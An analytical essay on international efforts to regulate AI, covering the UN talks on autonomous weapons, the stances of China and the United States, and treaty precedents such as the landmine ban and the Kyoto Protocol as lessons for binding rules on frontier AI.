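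On Friday night the supporters of a treaty made a series of concessions. They first accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning, the proposed wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

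Government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a significant achievement but spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

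The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes Thöni as saying that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". The change probably matters less than the campaigners fear. In 2019, on Russia's proposal, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty five years later. The more important difference is that the cybercrime committee's mandate specified a convention, while the mandate of the experts on autonomous weapons specifies only an "instrument", and any party can veto making it a protocol in 2028.

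Even if the United States had changed sides in Geneva, Russia's objections would have been enough to stop a treaty mandate under the consensus rule. On Løvold's account, Russia was still objecting after the supporters had made most of their concessions, and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* lists Israel as another opponent. Russia might have found it uncomfortable to hold out with fewer other opponents, but it has blocked work under this convention before with little embarrassment.

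A different American president might not have changed sides either. In December 2021, with Biden in office, the American delegation rejected a treaty on autonomous weapons and proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. His administration later voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject, which Trump's probably would not have done, but the resolution mainly asked for a report. American governments have disagreed about how friendly to be towards UN discussions of military AI, but they have agreed that they don't want to be bound.

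These talks are imperfect evidence about civilian AI. Armies expect autonomous weapons to give them an advantage in wars already being fought, so governments may resist limits on them more than they would resist, for example, a duty to report accidents. Still, it is hard to blame the outcome on a broad agenda, because the talks covered only autonomous weapons.

### China and other reluctant governments

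China has been much more vocal than the United States in supporting a UN role in governing AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions at the UN about an international institution for AI, and the next year China sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on capacity-building. But none of the AI texts it has endorsed legally limits what Chinese companies may develop. Its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation would need a founding agreement, which could be binding but might only require members to pay dues and attend meetings.

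China has been cautious even about some non-binding texts. In September 2024, at a separate summit in Seoul on military uses of AI, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action".

China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. But it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover only weapons that act without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once they have started, and change their own behaviour in unexpected ways. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept a binding ban that would require little of it or other countries.

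China does accept binding rules in some areas. It has strict domestic laws on AI, which require companies to register many public chatbots with the authorities. It is also a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit its chemical plants. But it has declined to join talks with the United States and Russia on limiting nuclear weapons, arguing that its own arsenal is much smaller.

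The nuclear precedent is the more worrying one for AI. A worldwide cap on training would freeze the leading models roughly where they are, and the best of those are American. Chinese officials could reasonably see a cap as a way to keep China in second place. They might prefer a cap that let China catch up first, but even an American government that supported a treaty in principle would find that hard to accept. Even without Trump's wish to keep the American lead, China's wish to end it would remain an obstacle.

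The two countries can also use each other as an excuse. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. China signed it in 1996 but, like the United States, has never ratified it. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. American approval in 1999 might have persuaded some of the other states to ratify, which is the best argument for treating American opposition as the main obstacle. But India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed the treaty, and their reasons have much more to do with their neighbours than with the US Senate.

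Countries other than the great powers are also reluctant to accept binding rules. Within weeks of the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy argued against strict EU rules for the most general AI models and proposed that companies follow codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising start-up that the rules would have covered. The EU adopted binding rules anyway, because its laws don't need every member's consent. Japan's AI law of 2025 relies mostly on cooperation and contains no fines. In 2023, India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States voted for.

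By contrast, most of the countries whose leaders called for binding rules in September 2026 have no frontier AI company, so they would give up less by accepting the rules.

American support could still make a large difference. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most of the world joined even though the treaty let only five states keep nuclear weapons. The two superpowers could also offer or withhold a great deal. This precedent suggests that American support is most valuable when the country's main rival wants the same treaty. In 1967 both rivals already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop others from getting them. It would be harder for the United States and China to agree to an AI treaty that restrained both of them.

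### Landmines and greenhouse gases

Other governments can go ahead with a treaty that the United States does not join. They did so twice in the 1990s, with very different results.

In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that now deals with autonomous weapons, tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa at the end of 1997 and sign a treaty banning them. The negotiators met in Oslo under rules that let them adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in South Korea, and left when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed, and the treaty entered into force in March 1999.

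About 160 states now belong to the Mine Ban Treaty, and they have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the United States used hardly any anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. It had banned exports in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty can explain only part of this restraint.

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels. Five months before governments adopted it, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that left out commitments for developing countries, as Kyoto did. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never sought the Senate's approval, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

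The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the industrialised countries that ratified it had produced at least 55 per cent of the whole group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 per cent and Russia 17 per cent. Once the United States rejected the protocol, the other countries could reach only about 47 per cent without Russia, which gave Russia a veto. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect the next year.

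The Kyoto Protocol was binding, but it had little effect on the world's total emissions. Nearly all the countries that remained bound by their targets met them, some by paying for cuts elsewhere. Canada withdrew when it was far from meeting its own. World emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels still grew by about half between 1990 and 2012, and most of the growth came from countries without targets, above all China.

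The difference lies mostly in what a country gains by acting alone. Clearing minefields protects a country's own farmers and children whether or not Russia does the same, while a country that cuts its emissions pays the cost itself and shares the benefit with the whole world. The distribution of the problem also matters. Many countries laid mines, so a treaty without the great powers could still cover much of the harm, whereas a few large economies produce most of the world's emissions.

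Even the landmine treaty depends on what outsiders do. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave, because Russia had attacked Ukraine and was using mines there on a huge scale. They had been willing to give up a weapon that Russia kept, but only while they thought an invasion was unlikely.

Autonomous weapons resemble landmines in some ways. Dozens of countries can build simple versions, and a ban among most of them would limit how widely the weapons spread and might make their use less respectable. Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem will now have to leave the consensus forum, as Canada did. They could write a stronger treaty that way, but it would not restrain the armies with the most advanced systems, and countries that feel threatened by those armies might refuse to join.

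Frontier AI looks much more like Kyoto, and in one respect worse. Suppose American and Chinese companies carry out nine tenths of the training that worries governments. Even a perfectly enforced ban in every other country would cover only the remaining tenth, and some of that training could move to the United States or China. Kyoto's parties reduced their own share of emissions, and every tonne they avoided helped a little. But if the danger is that a single uncontrolled model causes a catastrophe, stopping a tenth of the attempts may only delay it slightly.

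Other countries have some leverage that Kyoto's parties lacked. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. Together, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could slow AI development in both the United States and China. They are unlikely to try this against the United States, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on its military protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts that give the US government some control over their sale.

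Access to markets is a more realistic tool. The EU's AI Act already applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it trained the model. A treaty among the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and others could require companies to pass the same tests to sell in any of their markets. This would bind American companies without a vote in the US Senate. But Vance has said that the administration will not accept more foreign pressure on them, so the treaty's members would have to expect tariffs or other retaliation.

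Such a treaty would work best for products, though companies could respond by releasing a model late in member countries or not at all, as some have already done in Europe. It would have the least effect on a model that a company uses only internally, for instance to speed up its research, because that model never reaches a customer. Only the government of the country where the company works can send in an inspector, and for most of the leading companies that country is the United States or China.
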